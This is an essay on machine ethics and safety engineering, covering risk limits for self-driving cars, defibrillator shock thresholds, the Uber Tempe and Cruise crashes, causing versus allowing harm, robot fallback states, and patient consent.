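The result of this test depends on who receives the device. Suppose an implant kills 5 in every 1,000 patients through faults and complications, and prevents 80% of deaths from a certain heart rhythm. If 50 in every 1,000 patients would die of that rhythm without the implant, it prevents 40 deaths and causes 5. If only 5 in every 1,000 would, it prevents 4 deaths and causes 5. The implant passes the test only for the higher-risk group, so a manufacturer that widens the market for its device has to repeat the calculation.

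When a standard lets the manufacturer choose the criteria, the manufacturer has an incentive to choose convenient ones. The main safeguards are that it must choose them before it knows how the device performs, and that an outside body can check its reasoning.

### One death in ten million hours

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. A footnote in the 2022 text gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

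A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would log 36.5 million hours a year, so it could cause three or four deaths a year and still meet the EU criterion. A person who rode in one for an hour a day would face a yearly risk of death of at most about 1 in 27,000, even if everyone killed were a passenger riding alone. That risk is within HSE's tolerable band. Loro reports that American drivers covered about 94 million miles per road death in 2014. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3 million hours, so the EU criterion is roughly three times as strict. The gap is smaller in Europe, where the roads are safer.

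The figure is not binding. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the record of careful and competent human drivers, and current technology. They may use a different measure if they can show that it rules out unreasonable risk. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this when the regulation was in draft, arguing that public authorities should set the acceptable level of safety. The objection is strong because a company that chooses both the test and the pass mark has a conflict of interest.

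The regulation sets a firmer limit by defining "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk to occupants and other road users higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. A car that made its passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe could still stay within this limit, because it applies only to overall risk.

### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its records are the best available evidence on whether such cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026, and found 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury. By June, over a total of about 271 million miles, Waymo had counted 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

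Waymo also reports that its cars had 357 fewer airbag crashes and 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers would have had. That works out to about 78 airbag crashes instead of 435, and about three serious-injury crashes instead of 58. The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, so Waymo cannot improve its figures by blaming other drivers.

A car this much safer than the average driver easily meets a ceiling of "no worse than a human". But the comparison is Waymo's own, and it uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it is weak evidence about safety on motorways. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The careful and competent driver mentioned in the EU regulation would be harder to beat.

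Deaths are too rare to compare directly. At the 2014 American rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Loro, citing the research organisation RAND, says it would take about 400 million miles without a death to be 99% confident that a self-driving car has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths very likely, but does not show how much deaths have fallen.

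A standard that only requires cars to be safer than human drivers also leaves out HSE's requirement to keep reducing risk. If a cheap software update would fix a fault in a Waymo car, the company ought to fix it even if the car is already safer than a human driver.

### Small risks that add up

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit a person's total risk. Suppose a city lets a delivery robot impose at most a one-in-a-million risk of death on a pedestrian each time it passes her. If robots pass her a thousand times in a year, each at the maximum risk, her risk for the year is about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times HSE's limit for the public, even though every robot stayed within its own limit. The Munich planner doesn't limit total risk either, because its limit applies to one path at a time.

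A yearly limit for each person would cap the total risk from all robots, but operators would have to track a pedestrian's movements to know how much of her limit other robots had already used. It would be more practical for the city to estimate how many robots a frequent pedestrian encounters in a year and divide the yearly limit by that number. With a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 encounters, each encounter could carry a risk of at most 1 in 10 million.

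Small risks also add up across a population. If 60 million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying each year, which HSE calls broadly acceptable, an average of 60 die each year. HSE recognizes that such a total can be unacceptable even when no individual's risk is high. For accidents that might kill many people at once, it uses curves that show how often an accident could kill at least a given number of people.

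Those curves would miss the kind of shared error that worries critics of risk-neutral fleets. If one software fault killed a pedestrian in each of 50 cities, the curves would show 50 separate accidents with one death each. A regulator of robots would need to group deaths by cause instead of by crash.

### When every option is over the ceiling

A regulator can ban an activity that is too risky, but a robot that is already moving may have no acceptable option left. Suppose a driverless bus's brakes partly fail on a hill. The bus's limit in an emergency is a 10-in-1,000 chance of death for any one person. It can take three paths, and the table gives each person's chance of dying, out of 1,000, on each path.

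| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | People over the ceiling | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 | 3 | 6 |
| Right | 14 | 10 | 10 | 34 | 1 | 4 |

If the bus may never exceed the ceiling, no path is permitted, and its program fails in the same way as Scheutz's list of forbidden actions. The program needs another rule, but the obvious candidates select different paths. The left path has the lowest total risk. The middle path has the lowest maximum risk to any one person. The right path puts the fewest people over the ceiling and exceeds it by the least in total.

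The right path looks good only because the last two measures ignore any risk up to the limit. Compared with the left path, it lowers the cyclist's risk by 3 but raises the passenger's by 1 and the pedestrian's by 10. Those measures ignore the pedestrian's extra risk because it brings her exactly to the limit. The middle path is also hard to defend, because it lowers the highest individual risk by 1 but leads to ten more deaths per thousand emergencies.

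If no path meets the ceiling, the bus should probably ignore it and rank the paths as it would have ranked acceptable ones. The left path has the lowest total risk. It also has the lowest score if the designer squares each person's risk to give extra weight to the people most at risk. It scores 338, compared with 396 for the right path and 432 for the middle one.

One objection is that designers have little reason to prevent emergencies if the ceiling no longer applies in them. Loro describes a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, so that a car must hit either her or an oncoming vehicle. If the car had been going more slowly, it could have braked in time. The ceiling should therefore apply to the earlier choice of speed, and the risk of that choice should include the chance of leaving the car with only bad options. Operators should also investigate every case where a robot exceeded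 its ceiling, since frequent breaches suggest it takes too much risk before emergencies arise.

### Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk by others, however small the risk. Other considerations can override a *prima facie* right, and without that exception nobody could drive a car or light a fire. He therefore rejects the idea, implied by a ceiling, that a risk far enough below it needs no justification.

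Hansson allows someone to impose a risk on a person if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ordinary driving can meet this condition, because most people accept a small risk from other people's cars and in return get to travel, receive deliveries and call an ambulance. A company that tested its delivery robots in a poor district so that it could serve a rich one would not meet it, even if each resident's risk were below one in a million. HSE's limits on individual risk would not rule out such testing, although HSE recognises that risks can fall unfairly on vulnerable groups.

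The condition also handles accumulated risk better than a ceiling on each action does, because it applies to the whole system of risks that a person lives with. Its weakness is that "advantage" can be read too narrowly or too broadly. The cyclist who never rides in a car gets little from self-driving cars, so if she has to benefit from them specifically, she can veto them for everyone. If it is enough that she benefits from the economy as a whole, hardly any technology would fail the condition.

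The condition is more useful to a city deciding which robots to allow than to a robot choosing a path, since a self-driving car cannot judge the fairness of a social system in half a second. Using it, the city would also consider what the people at risk get in return, which a ceiling on risk leaves out.

### How sure a machine must be before it acts

The rule for an action threshold comes from comparing expected harms. Suppose a robot has detected a possible danger and can either intervene or wait. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm of a false alarm, and *M* the harm of a miss.

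| | Danger is real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene | 0 | *F* |
| Wait | *M* | 0 |

Intervening has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Intervening is better when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), so the robot should intervene when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Doctors have used a rule of this form since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis.

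If a needless emergency stop scores 1 for harm and hitting a pedestrian scores 499, the car should brake when the chance that a person is in the way is above 1/500, or 0.2%. At a 1% chance, braking has an expected harm of 0.99 and driving on has an expected harm of 4.99, so the car should brake. At a 0.1% chance, the expected harms are about 1.0 and 0.5, so the car should drive on.

Designers can also use the formula backwards to find how an existing threshold weighs the two harms. If a car brakes only when the estimated probability that a pedestrian is in its path is at least 10%, the threshold implies that hitting a pedestrian is nine times as bad as a needless stop. Few designers would defend that ratio, but they may have chosen it without noticing.

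When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, most alarms will be false. Suppose a car checks for pedestrians 10,000 times for every time one is really in its way, and its detector is right 99% of the time. It will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is only about 1%. That is still above the 0.2% threshold, so the car should brake every time, but passengers would hate the constant braking and drivers behind would run into the car. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more pedestrians, whereas a better detector can reduce both errors.

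The two-way choice is also too simple for most robots. *M* should include only the harm that acting now would prevent. If the robot can wait a moment, learn more and still act in time, waiting does little harm, so the threshold for acting now should be higher. Gentler actions should have lower thresholds. If easing off the accelerator does a hundredth of the harm of an emergency stop and would also prevent the collision, the car should do it once the risk reaches about 0.002%.

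### The implanted defibrillator

Some people with weak hearts are at risk of a fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, that can kill them within minutes. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and treats such a rhythm with a shock or a burst of rapid pacing. It can also treat a harmless rhythm by mistake, because fast rhythms that begin above the ventricles can look similar and a healthy heart can beat very fast during exercise. A needless shock is painful and may damage the heart muscle.

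The device does not calculate *p* directly. It acts when the heart rate has stayed above a set limit for a set time, because a faster, longer-lasting rhythm is more likely to be dangerous. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors used to think that preventing sudden death required low rate limits and short delays. The formula seems to support that view. If a needless treatment scores 1 and a death scores 999, the device should act at a probability of only 0.1%.

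The MADIT-RIT trial tested this belief (American College of Cardiology, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy*, 2012). It randomly assigned 1,500 patients with new devices and no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms to one of three settings. The table gives the delay before treatment at each heart rate.

| Beats per minute | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
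|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | 2.5 seconds | Monitor only | 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

All three settings triggered quick action against the fastest rhythms, which are the most dangerous and leave the least time to wait. They differed mainly in how they handled slower rhythms.

| Share of patients | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
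|---|---|---|---|
| Had treatment for a non-ventricular rhythm | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had a shock for a non-ventricular rhythm | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Had treatment for a ventricular rhythm | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Waiting longer prevented most of the needless treatments, and patients did not faint more often. Nearly all of the prevented treatments were pacing. The differences in needless shocks were small enough to be due to chance.

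The fall in treatments for ventricular rhythms is more surprising. Doctors call these treatments "appropriate" because the device identified the rhythm correctly. More than half of them disappeared under the new settings without any increase in fainting or death, so many of the rhythms must have stopped by themselves. The danger that matters for the formula is a rhythm that will not stop in time, and under the old settings the device acted before anyone could tell whether the rhythm would stop.

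Waiting also does much less harm than missing a rhythm, because the device can still treat the patient a minute later. If a 60-second delay adds an average harm of 9 instead of 999 when a slower ventricular rhythm is present, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 10%. If needless treatment is also three times as harmful as doctors thought, the threshold rises to 25%. These scores are only illustrative, but they show how the same formula can support the opposite policy once the harms are better known.

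The results on deaths need more caution. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths with conventional settings, 16 with high-rate settings and 21 with delayed ones. The risk of death was 55% lower in the high-rate group than in the conventional group (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%), but the reduction in the delayed group could have been due to chance. The American College of Cardiology treats the results as a reason for further study and suggests that pacing itself may harm some patients. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* reports that needless shocks doubled the risk of death in an earlier trial, but patients with sicker hearts may also have more of the rhythms that trigger such shocks.

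Other evidence supports waiting. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes ADVANCE III, a trial in which implanted defibrillators acted after either 18 of 24 beats were fast or 30 of 40 were. Patients with the longer setting had fewer needless shocks and fainted no more often. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. About 1.9% had symptoms from slower rhythms that went untreated, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting.

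In 2015, international experts recommended that implantable defibrillators wait longer and use higher heart-rate limits before treating a fast heartbeat. They updated this advice in 2019. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that from about 2013, doctors raised the limit for children to 220–250 beats per minute. Needless shocks fell quickly, and the devices still treated life-threatening rhythms.

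*Impact of Statement-Concordant Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Programming on Therapy Reduction* (Koya, Temma and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 patients at a Japanese hospital whose defibrillators were set according to the expert advice with 63 similar patients whose defibrillators were not. In the first group, 11% had any treatment from the device, against 33% in the second. Needless shocks were rare, affecting three patients in the first group and two in the second. The patients were not randomly assigned, and the hospital adopted the newer settings in late 2021, when the use of newer heart drugs may also have been growing.

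One patient in that study had a dangerous rhythm that the device failed to treat because a drug had slowed it to below the rate limit. The limit had been a reasonable test for danger before the patient took the drug, so doctors need to review a device's settings when they change a patient's medicine.

Better sensing can reduce needless shocks without a longer wait. A newer type of defibrillator, with its lead outside the heart and veins, sometimes counts signals from the upper chambers as extra beats. Its maker added a program to filter out those signals. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports that 7.1% of patients then had a needless shock in the first year, compared with 9.8% in the earlier trial. Doctors had also become more experienced with the device, so it is not yet clear how much of the improvement came from the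 program.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber also made a machine wait to avoid false alarms, with a much worse result. In March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the car's program did |
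|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 | Planned to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43 | Predicted a collision and held back braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | Handed control to the operator, who had turned the wheel |

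Uber called the one-second pause "action suppression". The company worried that the car would otherwise brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist. During the pause, the program checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator was supposed to take over. The car gave her no alert when the pause began, and she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the previous six seconds.

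A delay made sense for the defibrillator because many fast heart rhythms stop by themselves and the device can still treat the rest a minute later. In Tempe, the pause lasted one second when only 1.2 seconds remained before the crash. By then the program had predicted that the woman was in the car's path, so the danger was far above any sensible threshold.

After the pause, the program checked whether the hardest braking that Uber allowed could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car slowed only gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber seriously misjudged *M* by treating braking as useless unless it prevented the collision, since a slower impact is much less likely to kill. If the car had braked at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at roughly 17 to 25 miles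 an hour instead of 39, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold. Uber would also have had to relax a separate limit on how abruptly braking could increase, which would otherwise have kept the impact speed at about 35.

The best chance to save her came earlier, 3.9 seconds before impact. The car was about 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking at less than 3 metres per second squared, far below the level that Uber defined as an emergency. It did not slow down because its program did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the program reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. If the program had assigned even a small probability to her walking on into the car's path, slowing gently would have been justified.

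Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection that Uber's system did not fully replace. After the crash, Uber changed its program to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a collision. The EU regulation now similarly requires an automated vehicle to cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h if a pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction.

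## Causing harm, allowing harm and stopping

A machine causes harm if its movement, or something it set going, is part of the chain of events that injures someone. It allows harm if it could have broken a chain that started without it but did not. In the Tempe crash, Uber's program held back the brakes for one second before the car hit a woman. This was causing harm rather than failing to rescue her, because Uber's own car ran into her. A car that rolls into a pedestrian causes her injuries even if its program changes nothing. The distinction does not depend on whether the machine is moving, since a delivery robot that drives past a choking man allows his death.

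Most people think causing a harm is worse than allowing an equally bad one. Expected harm doesn't reflect this difference, because it counts severity the same way whether the robot causes the harm or allows it. The rule "first, do no harm" depends on the difference, and Hutler and colleagues take that rule to forbid killing one person to save five. A designer who wanted a position between these two could give extra weight to the harms the robot causes, for example by counting killing one pedestrian as equal to failing to prevent ten deaths.

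### Why causing might be worse

Philippa Foot defended the distinction between causing and allowing harm with two rescue cases. In the first, a team driving to save five people from the tide leaves one person elsewhere to die, because there is no time to help both. In the second, the team can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people accept the first and reject the second. Foot explains the difference by arguing that the right not to be killed is stronger than the right to be rescued.

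Warren Quinn argued that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it because, if other people could injure you whenever it did more good overall, your body would in effect belong to everyone. Another argument is that a duty not to cause harm usually leaves people free to live as they like, whereas a duty to prevent every harm they could would take over their lives.

James Rachels replied with an example of two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in intending to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. He thought people believe otherwise because real killers usually have worse motives than real bystanders. But the example shows only that causing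 a death is not always worse than allowing one. A factor can matter in some cases and not in others, and here both men's wickedness may overwhelm every other consideration.

These arguments apply differently to a robot. A robot has no life for a duty of rescue to take over, though its time costs its owner money. Quinn's argument still applies because it is about the victim, and it matters little to someone who is run over whether a person or a program made the choice. So a robot should keep the rule against causing harm, but it has less excuse than a person for allowing harm.

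### Permissions that belong to people

The philosopher Linda Eggert thinks some of the moral rules about harming people do not apply to machines that decide for themselves whom to harm, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons.

One is the permission to favour oneself. A driver who could save five strangers only by steering off a cliff may choose not to. A car has no life of its own to protect, so it could only rely on its passenger's permission to favour themselves. But a government has to value all its citizens' lives equally, so it might have to ban a setting that protects the passenger in this way, even though the passenger could permissibly make the same choice when driving. Eggert does not say who should decide, a question close to Thoma's about whom a machine acts for. If the government may impose such a ban, the rules for cars and drivers differ.

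Soldiers also have excuses that weapons lack. A soldier who kills an innocent person under duress or on bad information may be only partly to blame. Nobody can blame or excuse a weapon, so Eggert argues that its rules must be stricter than a soldier's. This step is weaker because an excused killing is still wrong, so the soldier's own rules already forbade it. A weapon that followed those rules perfectly would not need stricter ones.

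Eggert's most interesting worry is that people could escape a moral rule by delegating an act to a robot. Pushing the man off the footbridge may be wrong partly because it reveals that the person pushing treats someone as a tool. A robot has no such attitude, so if that is the reason against pushing, an act forbidden to a person might be permissible for a robot. Eggert suggests avoiding this by basing a machine's rules on the rights of potential victims, for example by forbidding a weapon ever to kill civilians.

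An engineer who programs a robot to push people off bridges has calmly planned to use their deaths. Eggert objects that being able to hold designers responsible does not settle which rules a machine should follow. That is true in general, but the designer's responsibility seems to settle this case, because if planning to use someone's death is wrong, it is still wrong when the plan is written in software.

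### The sponge left inside the patient

Hutler and colleagues describe a case in which a surgical robot fails to remove a sponge from an incision and the patient gets an infection. They argue that once a robot has begun a task, failing to finish it can directly cause harm, even if the robot appears to have done nothing. That fits the definition above, because the sponge was in the patient only as a result of the operation. Likewise, if a care robot helps a patient halfway downstairs and then lets go, and the patient falls, the robot has caused the fall.

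The term "sphere of responsibility" refers to the harms a robot must avoid or prevent, which depend on its task and abilities. A care robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can detect the fall. It may have to stop a small child from swallowing something, while leaving a competent adult free to take risks. Responsibility in this sense determines which omissions count as the robot's doing, without implying blame.

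The weakness of this approach is that manufacturers write the job descriptions. A company could shrink the sphere by declaring that its robot only places sponges and that the nurses count them. What people have come to rely on the robot to do seems a better test, as it was for the care robot that stopped bringing medicine. If the nurses stopped counting because the robot had always done it, a missed sponge is the robot's omission, even if the manual lists counting as the nurses' job.

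### Do people blame robots for doing nothing?

Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues tested public opinion on this in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), using a trolley case set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and is heading for a wall. The only way to save them is to send the train down a side rail, where it will kill another miner. Some participants read about a repairman at the switch and others about an advanced repair robot. They learned what the repairman or robot did, judged whether it was morally wrong, and rated the blame from 0 to 100.

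| Decision | Called it wrong | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman diverts the train | 49% | 60 |
| Repairman does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot diverts the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

People blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing and less for diverting the train. But they still blamed the robot more for acting than for not acting, even though fewer of them called the action wrong. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report a stronger result from three further studies, in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action and did the reverse with humans. People also judged a robot more as they would judge a person when it looked humanlike.

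The gap between robots and humans disappeared in another experiment. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle gave 199 online participants a version that stressed that the train would slow down because it hit the miner, which made his death the means of saving the others rather than a side effect. Across both agents, about 36% of participants called diverting the train wrong and 16% called doing nothing wrong. Average blame was 42 for diverting the train and 22 for doing nothing. Scheutz and Malle caution that the change from side effect to means may not explain the result, because the new version also put more emphasis on saving lives and some readers of the original may already have thought of the death as a means.

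The order of the questions also affected the answers. Among participants who judged the repairman first, 14% thought it wrong of him to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people expect a machine to do nothing and then want a human to do better. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a general demand that robots act. Judgments that change this much with question order are also a weak basis for designing robots.

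Later work suggests that people don't simply want robots to save the most lives. In the eight experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 participants, the rescuer had to choose whom to save and couldn't do nothing. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. This agrees with Kauppinen's view of the students who jumped in front of a truck. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept either choice from a human lifeguard. They also accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not a machine's. The difference between what people want from humans and machines is smaller on the road, and *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies in which people wanted similar choices from drivers and self-driving cars.

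Some evidence suggests that people excuse a robot less readily than a human for standing by, but the result depends on the scenario. These participants were also judging a robot that understood the situation perfectly. A real robot that intervened by mistake would cause a needless death.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When a robot cannot safely continue, it enters a fallback state, and engineers usually have it stop. The practice comes from factories, where cutting power to an arm bolted to the floor inside a cage rarely hurts anyone. Stopping works less well for machines that people depend on. An insulin pump that stopped whenever it lost its sensor signal could cause ketoacidosis, so pumps generally fall back on a preset dose.

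A two-legged robot needs power just to stay upright. If a 1.75-metre-tall robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.75), or about 7 metres per second (26 km/h). A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still injure someone underneath.

The American company Agility Robotics has given its warehouse robot Digit an emergency stop that keeps the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Engineers call this a category 1 stop, while a category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop may fail if the robot's controls are faulty, because it relies on them.

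Suppose a worker is standing close enough for the robot to fall on her, and cutting the power has an expected harm of 6. A controlled stop has an expected harm of 0.1 if the controls are sound and 30 if they are faulty, since an arm might swing into her. If *p* is the probability of a fault, cutting the power is better when

30*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) > 6

which means when *p* is above about 20%. If she is out of reach of a fall, cutting the power endangers nobody, and the robot should do it at the first real sign of a fault. The better stop depends on where people are standing, so a single emergency procedure for every situation will sometimes be the wrong one.

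Agility's newer model, Digit 5, chooses between stepping out of people's way, standing still and sitting down, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. In the company's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Sitting is a sensible fallback, though it looks odd, because a seated robot doesn't have far to fall if it loses power.

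No international safety standard is in force for industrial mobile robots that have to balance. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance, the one for industrial arms does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap, and applies to robots that could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is due around the middle of 2028.

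Humanoid robots may start working outside safety cages before ISO finishes its draft standard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected this to happen within 18 months of October 2026. The draft also covers only workplaces that keep the public out. Robots in homes come under a separate ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, whose new edition was in the approval phase in June. Research on standards also lags, according to *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies that finds most work on physical safety and much less on standards.

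China has moved faster. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that the country's first six national standards for humanoids take effect in April 2027 and advise a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half strolling pace. A slow robot is easier to avoid and needs less room to stop. But the limit does little about falls, because a robot that loses power while standing still hits the ground almost as hard as one that was walking.

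### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over to get out of the traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

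Pulling over was the car's fallback. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate, found that the program had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to move out of the lane. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time, but the program did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked what it was before driving on.

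Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car enters when it cannot continue its trip, but someone still has to show that this state minimizes risk. Staying in the lane is risky too, because another car might run into the taxi. Suppose the chance of that on a city street is 1 in 1,000 and the severity is 20, for an expected harm of 0.02. If driving on with someone underneath has a severity of 80, pulling over is better only when the chance that someone is there is below 0.02/80, or 1 in 4,000. The chance is far higher than that when the car has just hit something it cannot identify, so it should stay where it is.

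On a motorway the answer could change. If the chance of a second crash is 1 in 20, staying put has an expected harm of 1, and the car should pull over unless the chance that someone is underneath is above 1 in 80. A rule of always staying put would have spared the woman in San Francisco, but it would endanger passengers in a car that broke down in fast traffic.

The human driver began the chain of events, and people can argue about how much of the first injury to attribute to the taxi. But the taxi clearly caused the injuries over the last 20 feet, by carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make everyone safer. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision.

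### An operation that cannot stop halfway

Surgery makes the problem harder because the safest response changes from minute to minute. When removing a kidney tumour, a surgeon often clamps the kidney's artery to limit bleeding, but a kidney without blood starts to suffer lasting damage after roughly half an hour. Suppose a robot is doing the operation and its main camera fails, leaving only a poorer backup. The robot can hold still until a surgeon takes over, withdraw its instruments, or carry on with the backup camera. The table gives made-up scores for the expected harm of each option.

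| When the camera fails | Hold still | Withdraw | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first incision | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Artery clamped, tumour half out | 15 | 40 | 8 |
| Kidney stitched, clamp off | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If something fails before the first incision, the surgical robot should stop, because the patient loses only time. While the artery is clamped, stopping is worse than continuing, and withdrawing is worst because the half-cut kidney would bleed. A robot that always froze when something failed would nearly double the expected harm at the most dangerous stage. Designers therefore have to estimate the harm of the fallback separately for each stage, as they would for any other action, and include the harm of both entering the fallback state and remaining in it.

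Someone may also order the robot to stop when nothing is broken. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes withdrawing a robot's authorisation from a fault, and points out that an action can be safe but unauthorised. If a hospital revoked the robot's permission while the clamp was on, stopping immediately would obey the order but damage the kidney. The robot therefore needs prior permission to finish the steps that make stopping safe. This permission should be narrow, because the robot could otherwise treat the rest of the operation as necessary for stopping safely.

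Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing industrial robots by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing what they do with an approved exit plan. Engineers could run this test thousands of times on a simulated surgical robot. Random timing is useful because designers tend to plan for failures between steps, when the robot isn't holding or cutting anything, but real failures also happen during steps.

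The results should affect the decision to start. A 1% chance of losing the camera while the artery is clamped would add 0.08 to the operation's expected harm if the robot can continue with the backup camera, and 0.15 if it can only hold still. If the backup is already broken, the robot cannot continue, and the surgeon should know that before the robot closes the clamp.

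## Consent to risk

The patient, as well as the surgeon, should know that the backup camera is broken. The patient agreed to the operation at a certain level of risk, and the fault raises that risk. If the surgeon finds the fault beforehand and doesn't tell the patient, the patient has not agreed to the operation at the higher risk.

Consent can make a harm permissible without reducing it. In *Would a BDSM Sex Robot Violate Asimov's First Law of Robotics?*, from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Ryan Calo gives the example of a boxing match. The law treats unwanted, harmful touching as battery, and a punch hurts as much in the ring as in the street. But no court would find battery in the ring, because each boxer accepted being hit by stepping into it. In the same article, the philosopher Patrick Lin adds that a robot would wrong someone who had asked for a painful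 act if it went too far despite their protests.

Agreeing to a risk is different from agreeing to the harm. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) treats consent to a risk as making the possible harm part of one's own plan. A patient who accepts a 2% chance of a stroke from surgery does not agree to have a stroke. But if he has one, the surgeon has not wronged him, provided the risk really was about 2% and the team took proper care.

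If a designer represents consent by lowering the severity of the harms a patient has accepted, the robot can cause more of those harms than necessary. Suppose a short incision scores 4 for harm and a long one scores 8, but the short one requires a longer anaesthetic, which adds 3. The short incision is better, with a total of 7 against 8. If the patient's consent halved the severity of incisions, the totals would be 5 for the short one and 4 for the long one, so the robot would make the long incision.

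Consent works better as a filter. The robot first removes every option the patient has not agreed to, then picks the remaining option with the lowest expected harm. If the patient has refused the safest treatment, the robot has to use a riskier one or none. Before an operation starts, the robot can always do nothing, so the filter always leaves at least one option. Once an artery is clamped, stopping is dangerous, so the patient's consent also has to cover the steps needed to finish safely.

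### Information, capacity and freedom

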